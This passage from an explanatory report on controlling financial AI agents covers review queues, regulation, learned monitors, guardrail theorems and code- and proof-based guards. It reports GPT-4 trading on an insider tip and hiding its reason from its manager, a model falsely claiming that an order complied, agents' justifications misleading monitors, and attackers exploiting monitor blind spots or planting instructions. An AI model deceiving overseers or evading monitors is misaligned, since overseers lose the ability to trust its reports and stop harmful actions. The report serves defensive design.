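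| Share escalated | Actions to review each day | Hours needed at three minutes each | Time per action with 10 hours of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 2% | 200 | 10 | 3 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 72 seconds |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 36 seconds |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 3.6 seconds |

Approving every action would take more than 60 full-time reviewers, which would use up much of the labour the agents were supposed to save.

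Lowering a threshold can make the firm less safe if it leaves reviewers less time for each action. In a hypothetical case, 20 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful. With a threshold of $50,000, the firm escalates 2% of actions, including 10 harmful ones. Reviewers spend three minutes on each escalated action and catch 80% of the harmful ones, or eight. The firm then lowers the threshold to $10,000 and escalates 10% of actions, including 16 harmful ones. If reviewers now have only 36 seconds for each action and catch 40% of the harmful ones, they will stop between six and seven, fewer than before. With enough staff to keep three minutes for each action, they would stop about 13, but the firm would pay for 40 more hours of review a day, or about eight hours for each additional harmful action stopped.

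If reviewers refuse to rush, a queue forms. At 5%, 500 actions arrive each day and 10 hours of careful work clears 200, so 300 are still waiting at the end of the first day and 600 at the end of the second. The guarantee still holds, since nothing goes out without a decision, but suppliers and clients go unpaid. Managers will then be tempted to approve the backlog in bulk. Someone who wanted to slip a bad payment past the reviewers could also create a backlog deliberately, for example by sending the firm hundreds of odd invoices.

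A firm can reduce reviewers' workload by reserving human review for cases that need judgment. The gateway can block any payment that no approver should allow, such as one to a sanctioned account, and automatically allow small payments to established payees up to a cumulative daily cap. Reviewers then see fewer actions, and errors are less rare among them, which should also make reviewers less likely to miss those errors.

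The firm can test whether the reviews work by inserting payments it knows are wrong and setting the gateway never to send them. Airports test screeners in a similar way by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers catch all of 30 test payments, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 10% of errors of that kind. Real errors may be harder to spot than invented ones.

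### What the Financial Stability Board asked for

The Financial Stability Board addressed weak reviews in its draft practices of June 2026, describing oversight as meaningful only when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggested that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, record when staff override the AI, and have live systems monitored by staff who did not help build them.

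For agents, the draft proposed that firms define which actions they prohibit and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original scope. It also told firms to investigate "rubber-stamping", where people approve an agent's recommendations every time without changing them. A 100% approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are inattentive or the agent made no mistakes that week, but test payments can help distinguish the two.

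According to the draft, people may be unable to keep up as firms use more AI, and AI may have to do some of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. This would reduce the review hours in the table above. But if a learned monitor selects which actions people see, they can't judge the ones it wrongly leaves out.

The Board published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved. In the final version, the Board describes more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

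Sending only high-risk payments to a person can use reviewers' limited attention better than sending every payment. The firm need not judge risk by size alone. A $4,000 payment to an account that a supplier changed yesterday may deserve more attention than a $60,000 payment that the firm has made every month for years. But to support a guarantee, the firm has to define "high risk" with tests that the gateway can apply, such as how recently the payee's account details changed.

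The Board also withdrew a draft proposal to adapt human resources controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, CNA reports. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

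The change affects how a firm should set approval limits. A manager may reasonably let an employee approve larger payments after two years of good work, because the employee's judgment is likely to stay much the same next month. An agent's record is weaker evidence once the firm has replaced its model or connected a new tool. Discipline and the fear of dismissal help keep employees honest, but they have no clear equivalent for an agent. Some employee controls, including individual identities and narrow access rights, do carry over, and the draft recommended both separately.

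The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and securities firms, responded to the draft in July. It asked the Board to keep the practices proportionate and based on principles, and not to turn them or the accompanying case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). The draft already described the practices as a menu rather than an international standard, and the Board's work does not bind firms.

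There is a good case for letting each firm set its own limits, since a payment of $50,000 is large for a small broker and trivial for a global bank. Citigroup's experience is a reason for more caution about letting firms decide whether to have a limit at all, because its New York desk had the right block for nine years while its London desk did not. A regulator could require every firm to have a hard limit on the total value of an agent's actions and let each firm choose the figure, much as the US market access rule does for brokers' credit and capital limits.

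### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

The Act's high-risk list includes only two uses specific to finance: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for detecting fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

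An agent that pays suppliers or trades shares for a firm is therefore not high-risk under either financial category. For a lending agent that is high-risk, Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person approve each decision. A lender that wants each decision held until a person approves it has to build that control into its own systems.

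## Investment agents told the rules: instructions and learned monitors

Human review takes staff time for every action a firm escalates. Writing the rules into the agent's instructions, or having a second model check the agent's proposals, costs much less. In recent tests of both methods in simulated investing and trading, models with the rules in their instructions still proposed many orders that broke those rules, and models that checked orders missed some violations and flagged many harmless records.

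### An admissibility contract

Researchers usually judge an AI investment adviser by the returns on its picks or by how closely they match a reference portfolio. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, first ask whether the client could carry out the advice within the portfolio's limits and without wasting money on fees. They call advice that passes this test admissible. A program checks each recommendation against a contract of eight conditions:

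1. It names only securities that the scenario allows.
2. It contains no more recommendations than the scenario's maximum.
3. Where the scenario asks for new holdings only, it names nothing the client already owns.
4. The orders add up to no more than the available cash.
5. No order is below a minimum size.
6. Splitting the money into several orders does not raise the total fee.
7. No holding or investment theme becomes too large a share of the portfolio.
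8. Every fact it cites appears in the scenario's list of facts.

Each condition has a fixed test. Under the seventh, for example, a holding can reach at most 1.3 times an equal share, or 13% in a portfolio of ten stocks. The eighth catches invented facts, but a recommendation can pass it by citing a real fact that does not support the advice. Like the treasury agent's gateway, the program gives the same answer for the same inputs, but in this study it only scored recommendations and did not block trades.

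The fifth and sixth conditions depend on the broker's fee, which is $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, with any part of $1,000 charged as a whole. For an order of *a* dollars, the fee is

*f*(*a*) = $2.50 × ⌈*a* / 1,000⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The contract lets the fee take at most 1% of an order, so the minimum order is $2.50 / 0.01 = $250.

One failed recommendation in the study splits $900 into two $450 orders. Both orders are above the minimum, and together they stay within the available cash. But the two orders cost $5.00 in fees, while a single $900 order would cost $2.50, so the recommendation fails the sixth condition. The failed recommendation came from a simple program that the researchers had built to make this mistake. Both AI models in the study passed this scenario with a single $900 order.

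Splitting an order is sometimes harmless. Two orders of $1,000 cost $5.00 in total, the same as one order of $2,000. If the adviser instead divides the $2,000 into $1,200 and $800, the first order costs $5.00 and the second $2.50, for a total of $7.50, and the recommendation fails. The adviser therefore has to know the rule and also calculate the cost for each set of amounts.

### Arithmetic and judgment

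The main test used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus-4.8, without tools. The researchers tested both models on 24 scenarios, made difficult by choosing amounts of cash around the points where the fee rises. They ran each scenario three times with each of three prompts, for 72 runs per model and prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5: admissible | Opus-4.8: admissible |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 60% | 53% |
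| The task and the rules in prose | 58% | 57% |
| The task and the fee arithmetic, already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Adding the rules in prose made almost no difference, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain most of the failures. The percentages correspond to about one more failure for GPT-5.5 and three fewer for Opus-4.8, changes that could easily be due to chance.

When the prompt contained only the task, all of GPT-5.5's failures were arithmetic errors. It made 29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders below the minimum, and some recommendations contained both mistakes. Most of Opus-4.8's failures were the 30 runs in which it gave no amounts. When the prompt included the finished arithmetic, GPT-5.5 made no errors and Opus-4.8 made one, recommending a stock the client already owned.

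Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed at computation, not judgment. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-5.5 but less direct for Opus-4.8, because leaving out an amount is not the same as getting a sum wrong, though supplying the sums did solve the problem. The choice of scenarios also shaped the result, since the researchers picked amounts that make fee arithmetic hard. A test built around clients with unusual needs would have given the models more chances to show poor judgment.

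A simple remedy for this kind of failure is to have ordinary code calculate the fees and pass them to the agent, which then chooses among investments. The firm still needs the check afterwards, because figures in a prompt are a soft control and nothing in the prompt stopped Opus-4.8's last error.

### Agreement with a reference

Barbieri and colleagues also compared admissibility with agreement, the share of a reference adviser's picks that another adviser chose. The reference adviser was a fixed program that ranks stocks by a formula. For this comparison, they ran five simple programs, each with a known behaviour, five times on each of 120 scenarios.

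One program copied the reference's picks but split the orders badly. It agreed with the reference 94% of the time, yet only 58% of its recommendations were admissible. The program that followed the contract correctly agreed 92% of the time, and all of its recommendations were admissible. A firm that ranked the two by agreement would have preferred the faulty one. Because the researchers built the fault in and chose the scenarios, the result shows that the two measures can rank programs differently, but not how often this happens among real advisers.

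The same caution applies to the common shortcut of accepting an agent's answer if a second model gives the same one. Two models can name the same stock and both get the size of the order wrong. Agreement with the reference was not a sign of better returns either. The researchers do not claim that their formula picks winning stocks, and in a backtest from January 2021 to June 2026, holding the study's 17 stocks in equal amounts returned 22.8% a year, compared with 20.7% for their own weighting.

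Admissible advice can also be bad. For instance, the contract has no condition about whether a client can afford to lose the money. A firm can add conditions, such as a list of restricted stocks, as long as it can define a test for each.

### Trading agents under pressure

An agent may also understand a rule and break it for profit. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) gives the best-known example. GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulated company, received an insider tip about a lucrative trade. It knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip and then hid its real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current models would behave this way.

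*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a broader task. Each agent started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. Every prompt stated the market's rules, the latest prices and the agent's holdings. A program then rejected any order that broke a rule or exceeded the agent's cash or shares. The researchers varied the rules, the agent's goal and whether it had a cautious or aggressive personality.

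The program rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, averaged over sessions. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed too few sessions for a comparable figure. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions, and those sessions counted as having no rejections.

Some of these orders were not entirely the agents' fault, because the standard prompt left out details the program used, such as which shares the agent had bought that day and could not yet resell. In a comparison where the agents also received those details, the program still rejected 7.8% of Astra's orders and 12.3% of Claude Fable's.

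Aggressive agents had more orders rejected than cautious ones (14.6% against 3.2% for Astra, and 28.8% against 9.0% for Kimi K3). Personality may not fully explain the gap, since the two groups traded on different simulated prices. A third goal, to make a profit while avoiding detection, had no consistent effect on rejections.

An earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, stated a rule but did not follow it. In a market that banned trades more than 10% away from the previous close, a stock had risen from $102.30 to $118.10. The model wrote that the 15.4% rise was far beyond the limit, but still tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule. The program rejected the order because the price was above the $112.53 maximum.

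These agents mostly failed to apply a rule, whereas GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment broke one it understood. The newer study therefore does not show whether current models would resist an insider tip. A price limit enforced outside the model works in both cases. A ban on insider trading is harder to enforce, because an order based on a tip can look exactly like a legitimate one. A firm can block trading in a company by putting it on a restricted list, but only if somebody knows to add it.

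### Misses and false alarms

Firms often use learned monitors for these less visible violations because the monitors can use context, such as the surrounding trades. Some are statistical models trained on past cases with known answers, and others are general language models given the rule in a prompt. Many produce a score, and the firm chooses the threshold above which the monitor blocks the action or alerts someone.

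A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by flagging a permitted action. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually reduces misses but adds false alarms. A monitor that flags everything has no misses, but it is useless because it doesn't separate violations from permitted actions.

Luo and colleagues tested monitors on 900 simulated trading records. Half of the records belonged to a pattern of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others.

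| Monitor | Manipulation caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% |
| Fixed rules written by hand | 72.2% | 79.7% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The most accurate monitor was logistic regression, a simple statistical method, applied here to 17 numbers calculated from the trades. It had the advantage of 900 labelled training examples from the same simulator, while the language models received none. Some of the correct answers depended on details the monitors could not see, so part of the error came from the test itself.

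The language models did worse when the researchers replaced account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones. A score combining the table's two columns fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. The table shows the results with neutral names because real manipulators are unlikely to choose revealing ones.

False alarms become a bigger problem when violations are rare. Claude Fable's figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless records. If one record in 1,000 involved manipulation, it would catch seven or eight of the ten real cases in 10,000 records and raise about 2,500 false alarms. Checking those false alarms at three minutes each would take staff about 125 hours.

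The agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor. In a second test, Luo and colleagues showed monitors 128 orders that the program had rejected, without revealing its decision. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also read the trading agent's reasoning and claims of compliance, it wrongly approved 19. An instruction to check the order explicitly reduced this to 2, and Claude Fable wrongly rejected none of the 128 valid orders in the same test. The effects were clear only for Claude Fable. Even so, a firm has little reason to show a monitor the agent's justification before the monitor has checked the order against the firm's records.

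### From a miss rate to a breach

A low miss rate can still make a breach likely over time. Suppose that a monitor misses a share *p* of violations and that an agent attempts *n* of them. If the attempts are independent, the monitor stops all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At least one therefore gets through with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a miss rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Only attempts to break a rule count towards *n*. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day and tries to break a rule in one of every 1,000 will reach 1,000 attempts in 100 days.

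The formula assumes that misses are independent, but a monitor's errors tend to cluster. In the test of rejected orders, the monitors missed only orders that broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing. They caught every order that broke the price limit or the ban on same-day resale. The same model also tends to judge similar cases the same way.

A monitor might catch every violation of 999 kinds and miss every violation of one other kind. If all 1,000 kinds are equally common, its average miss rate is 0.1%. A fault could then make an agent repeat a single kind of violation 1,000 times, much as Knight's router repeated one error. The monitor would have a 99.9% chance of stopping every attempt and a 0.1% chance of stopping none. The expected number of misses is still one, the same as with independent attempts, but the firm now faces a small risk of 1,000 breaches at once.

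An adversary changes the calculation further by choosing the cases. Someone who can keep trying different requests, or plant instructions in documents the agent reads, has an incentive to find a kind of violation that the monitor misses and repeat it. The 0.1% average came from a mixture of cases that the adversary has no reason to reproduce.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express the problem as a simple lower bound. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the monitor, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. If no use produces a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

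α × σ × λ.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds half the time and steals at least $100,000 each time. The expected loss is at least $5 per request, or $50,000 a day for a firm that handles 10,000 requests a day. Yet only one request in 20,000 is a successful attack, so the monitor could be right in more than 99.99% of cases and still allow these losses. To estimate σ, the firm needs people to test the monitor by trying to beat it, and the estimate will go out of date as attackers learn.

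### Probabilistic guarantees

Some monitors come with a probabilistic guarantee. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed to predict violations. Engineers first describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a household robot is in the kitchen, whether the stove is on and whether the robot has been away too long. ProbGuard then uses recorded runs to count how often the agent moves from each combination of facts to another. In one example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

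ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe, given its current state. If the chance falls below a threshold, it warns the agent or stops it. A similar monitor for the treasury agent might track whether a payee's bank details have just changed and whether anyone has confirmed them.

The guarantee concerns the accuracy of the estimate. Let *q* be the true probability of staying safe and *q̂* the estimate. Given enough recorded runs,

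Pr(|*q̂* − *q*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With the paper's values of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate will be within 10 percentage points of the truth for at least 95% of the samples engineers might collect. If ProbGuard estimates a 97% chance of staying safe, the true figure could be 87%, which would mean 13 violations in every 100 such runs. Reducing the margin from 10 points to one takes roughly 100 times as many recorded runs. Even a perfect estimate would give the firm only the probability of a violation, whereas the gateway rules out violations as long as its assumptions hold.

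Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving systems they tested would need between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for this guarantee. A stronger version for household agents would need between 530 and about 100,000. They used 30 runs in each experiment and acknowledge that the guarantee therefore did not apply to the monitors they tested. Their results show that a monitor with little data can still give useful warnings. In the driving tests, it warned of every violation. At the most lenient threshold it flagged none of the safe runs, but it flagged 75% of them at the next threshold and all of them at the strictest.

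The calculation also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what the agent does next. If the treasury agent behaves differently after a refused payment, and no fact records the refusal, the estimates can be wrong no matter how many runs the engineers collect.

Most importantly, the estimate holds only if future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new model, a new tool or a change in the invoices that customers send can alter the frequencies. An attacker can also alter them by looking for situations missing from the records. A firm that relies on such a monitor should collect new runs after every significant change and not rely on the old estimate until it has them. A $50,000 limit in the gateway does not depend on past runs, so it holds even for kinds of payment that nobody has seen before.

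### What the impossibility proofs establish

The filters, rules and monitors around a language model are often called guardrails. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules, according to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*. If the proof applied to every kind of control, it would seem to cast doubt on the payment gateway too.

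The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is much narrower. It considers the prompts that a policy blocks and a program that checks proofs, and says that the program can never confirm some true statements. In the proof, these statements have the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*", where the prompt is one that the policy already blocks. They concern how short a program that outputs the prompt can be, not whether the prompt is harmful or would get past a guardrail.

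Vassilev then asserts in one sentence that some prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the theorem. A system that refuses every prompt would be useless, but it is a counterexample. NIST's practical advice, which is sensible even without the theorem, is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

A more useful result has to account for the legitimate requests that a guardrail should let through, as Amer and colleagues do in a preprint from November 2026. For a model that can produce any finite text, they prove that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly classifies any text as forbidden or permitted. The result holds because a perfect guard would itself be such a procedure.

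Some policies are undecidable even though their wording is clear. For example, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever take a harmful action. Every guard for that policy will misjudge infinitely many outputs, but those outputs may almost never occur, so this does not determine how often the guard errs in practice. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error and does not show that guardrails are ineffective. The theorem also does not apply to a model with a fixed maximum output length. A perfect guard for such a model exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build.

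The same preprint shows that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as payments above $50,000 without an approval, if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. It may be impossible to predict from an agent's plan whether the agent will ever request such a payment, but the gateway only has to recognise the request when it arrives. The theorem cannot yet be applied to the fair treatment of clients, because nobody has defined precisely which actions count as unfair.

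### Where soft controls help

Some rules, such as fair treatment of clients, cannot be fully tested. The gateway cannot check, for example, whether a letter explains a delayed withdrawal honestly. An instruction to be candid may improve most letters, and a monitor that reads them may catch some of the bad ones. Neither can guarantee that every letter is honest, but clients still benefit from fewer misleading ones. Where a firm can write a rule as code, or generate a reliable check from the policy's text, it should do that as well.

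Soft controls also reduce how often hard controls have to refuse an action. In the investment study, a gateway that enforced the contract would have refused 40% of GPT-5.5's recommendations and 47% of Opus-4.8's when the prompt contained only the task. With the arithmetic in the prompt, it would have refused almost none. Each refusal delays the order, and in a fast market the opportunity may be gone before the agent corrects it. If the firm escalates refused actions to reviewers, fewer refusals also give them more time for each one.

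Wang and colleagues' tests on household agents show the trade-off between warning an agent and stopping it. Without ProbGuard, the agents behaved unsafely in 41% of cases and completed 59% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at its strictest threshold, unsafe behaviour fell to 3%, but the agents completed only 10% of tasks. When it instead warned the agent at the same threshold and let it reconsider, unsafe behaviour fell to 14% and the agents completed 48% of tasks. A warning may be the better choice when a firm can reverse the harm cheaply, but unsafe behaviour in 14% of cases is far too high for payments that nobody can recall.

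Instructions also help a learned monitor by reducing the number of violations it has to catch. With the 0.1% miss rate, cutting the agent's attempted violations from 1,000 to 10 lowers the chance of at least one breach from 63% to about 1%, if the misses are independent. The real benefit may be smaller, because the violations that remain after good instructions could be the hardest to recognise.

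Telling the treasury agent about the $50,000 limit is therefore useful even though the gateway enforces it, because the agent can then request the second approval before it submits a large payment. If the agent ignores the instruction, the gateway blocks the payment and the supplier is paid slightly later.

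## Written policy turned into code and into proofs

A gateway can enforce only rules written as code, but most of a bank's rules are in policy documents that lawyers and compliance officers wrote for people. Programmers can translate these documents by hand, but the work is slow and there is more of it each time the policy is revised. Language models can now draft the translation, and some researchers also use mathematical proofs to check it. If a model misreads the policy while drafting the code, the firm has a chance to find the mistake before the agent moves any money.

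### Compiling a policy into guards

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-phase system built at IBM. Before the agent starts work, language models read the policy document and write a guard for each tool, which is a small program that checks a proposed call against that tool's rules. While the agent works, the system runs the guard before each call. If the guard finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

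The first phase begins by matching rules to tools. In the airline policy the researchers used, customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours, but later cancellations of cheaper tickets generally require travel insurance. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling. These rules all apply to the cancellation tool. For each rule, the model records the sentences it relied on and writes examples of requests that comply and that don't. For instance, cancelling an economy booking after 18 hours complies, while cancelling an uninsured one after 36 hours is a violation. The model sets aside any rule that a guard could not check with the available information, and gives the reason so that an expert can review it.

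A model then turns the examples into tests, writes the guard, and revises it until it passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts. The guard can use the details of the call, the conversation so far and the company's data. Experts can correct the list of rules before the model writes any code and review the code afterwards.

### The airline test

The researchers tested the guards on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. An agent with 14 tools serves simulated customers under a written policy, and the benchmark compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. Because the tasks involve airline customer service, the results are only indirect evidence about payments or trading.

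Of the 50 tasks, the researchers used the 22 in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each ten times. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts when the policy was only in its instructions, and in 68.5% with automatically generated guards. The guards raised the number of tasks in which the agent succeeded all ten times from 5 to 11. Showing it the policy again before each action raised that number to 6 at most.

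These figures measure completed tasks, not policy violations. A task can fail for reasons unrelated to policy, and a guard can't make the agent take a step that the policy requires. The study doesn't report how many forbidden calls got past the guards, but separate tests of the two building steps suggest that some could have.

GPT-4o had the best overall score at matching rules to tools and found 77% of the relevant passages. When the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the document, its score for finding the right passages fell from 0.80 to 0.65. GPT-4.1 wrote the best guards, which passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when the model worked from a list of rules that people had prepared, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. Newer models would probably do better.

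Even if a generated guard works as a hard control, it will let through every violation of a rule the model overlooked. Missing rules are harder for a reviewer to spot than wrong ones, because the reviewer has to compare the guards with the whole policy document. To help reviewers, Zwerdling and colleagues built a screen that highlights the parts of the policy the model has not linked to any tool.

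### Hand-written rules and verified code

Instead of generating the rules, researchers can make them easier for people to write. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider, although the last is only a soft control.

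With hand-written rules, a household robot agent carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories. Without them, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules slightly reduced its success on safe tasks, from 59% to 54%. They also prevented violations in all eight driving scenarios and caught over 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. However, the researchers wrote the rules for risks they knew were in the tests, so the results show that the language can express useful rules, but not that its users would anticipate the right risks.

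Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, catching 87% of risky programs and preventing violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. By the usual definition of recall, the rules missed about 29% of hazardous tasks, but the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of hazards caught, so the true miss rate is unclear.

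Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One meant to protect critical configuration files covered only those named in its examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as a ban on pouring any liquid, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. A model translating a payment policy could make both kinds of mistake, for example by applying a limit to wire transfers but not card payments, or by blocking payroll along with payments to new suppliers.

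*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that the guard's code meets a formal specification. A language model writes the guard in Python and, separately, a list of formal constraints on what the code must do. The system can ask the user to resolve ambiguities in the request, and it tests the code. The program Nagini then tries to prove that the code meets the constraints for every possible input. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise its work.

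The researchers tested VeriGuard against attacks such as malicious instructions planted in the data an agent reads. On average, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents built on four models, and none succeeded against the same agents with VeriGuard. But a language model that judged each action without proof also stopped every attack. VeriGuard's main advantage over this other guard was that agents completed more tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, they completed 63% of tasks with VeriGuard and 40% with the other guard.

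The researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, and successful attacks fell to zero before the formal proof was added. The proof may still catch errors that the benchmark doesn't trigger, but these results don't measure that. Blocking had a clearer effect, since 11.9% of attacks succeeded when VeriGuard only warned the agent about a violation and let it make a new plan.

VeriGuard's guarantee also depends on two language models. One writes the constraints, so the user has to check that they match the intended policy, as Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge. While the agent is working, the other extracts from its output the values that the verified code checks. If that model reads $60,000 as $6,000, the code will approve the payment. A payment gateway can avoid this problem by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

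### One rule in three forms

The treasury agent's first rule shows how a policy changes as it moves from English to code and then to a formal statement. In English, the rule is "no payment above $50,000 without a second approver". A simple guard in Python could be:

```python
def allow(payment):
    if payment.amount <= 50000:
        return True
    return any(a.approver_id != payment.requester_id
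               for a in payment.approvals)
```

The guard allows any payment of up to 50,000. For a larger one, it looks for an approval from somebody other than the requester.

The same rule can be a formal statement in Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs:

```lean
def Compliant (p : Payment) : Prop :=
  p.amount > 50000 →
    ∃ a ∈ p.approvals, a.approverId ≠ p.requesterId
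```

The arrow means "implies" and ∃ means "there exists", so the statement means that if the amount is above 50,000, at least one approval comes from someone other than the requester.

If agent 7 requests a $60,000 payment and employee 12 approves it, a proof of compliance consists of that approval and evidence that 12 and 7 are different. A $40,000 payment does not meet the condition about the amount, so it complies automatically. For a $60,000 payment with no approvals, no proof of compliance exists.

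Lean checks proofs with a small program called its kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The firm does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so a language model can write it. The kernel's small size fits Anderson's condition that the part of a system that enforces the rules should be small enough for people to examine.

A firm can require a new proof for each payment, or it can prove once that the guard is correct for all payments. In the second case, the theorem is that whenever `allow` returns true, the payment is compliant. A guard that refused every payment would satisfy this theorem, so the firm should also prove that the guard allows every compliant payment. For a rule this short, a proof adds little, because a reviewer can compare the code with the statement. Proofs are more useful when a policy has dozens of rules with exceptions that affect one another.

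### The Lean-Agent Protocol

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a system for financial firms, the Lean-Agent Protocol, in which each action needs a proof. The firm first prepares its rules:

1. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the capital available that day.
2. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic AI, translates the rule into Lean.
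3. Lean checks that the translation is valid code, and Aristotle repairs any errors that Lean finds.
4. The firm stores the finished rules in a repository that nobody can alter.

When an agent proposes a trade, the system decides whether to allow it:

1. A program intercepts the call and collects the details of the trade and current facts, such as the available capital.
2. It combines them into a formal statement that this trade satisfies the stored rules.
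3. Lean tries to prove the statement.
4. If the proof succeeds, the gateway sends the order. Otherwise, it blocks the order and records the error.

With $20 million available, Lean could prove that a $1.8 million trade is within the 10% limit, but it couldn't prove this for a $2.3 million trade. The system fails closed, so it blocks any trade that Lean doesn't prove is within the limit, even if a proof exists and Lean fails to find it.

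The project has published code and a demonstration, but the paper reports no experiments. It doesn't measure how many rules Aristotle translated correctly or how often the system blocked the wrong trades. The paper's five-microsecond speed figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions that Amazon has modelled in Lean. Those tests timed a permission check and did not include looking up a firm's capital, building a statement about a trade and proving it.

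Under Rashie's plan, the system would first run in "shadow mode", checking agents' actions afterwards without blocking any. The firm would compare the results with human compliance reviewers' decisions to measure how often the translation was wrong. The system would start blocking actions in real time only later. The shadow stage would supply much of the evidence the proposal now lacks.

Rashie also claims that the protocol directly satisfies the US market access rule. A correct formal limit could serve as one of the pre-trade checks the rule requires, but so could a few lines of ordinary code. The broker would still have to meet the rule's other requirements.

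A sandbox, which isolates running code from the rest of a computer, can stop code from reading the firm's files. Rashie says it would contain the damage if an attacker corrupted the translation, but the gateway would still send a harmful trade to the market if the corrupted rule permitted it.

### A Lean guard with test results

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a Lean guard that needs no new proof for each action, because they had proved in advance that its decision program correctly applies any policy written in the program's language. Their finished policies have 45 rules in 583 lines and cover 43 tools for airline, retail and telecoms customer service. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them.

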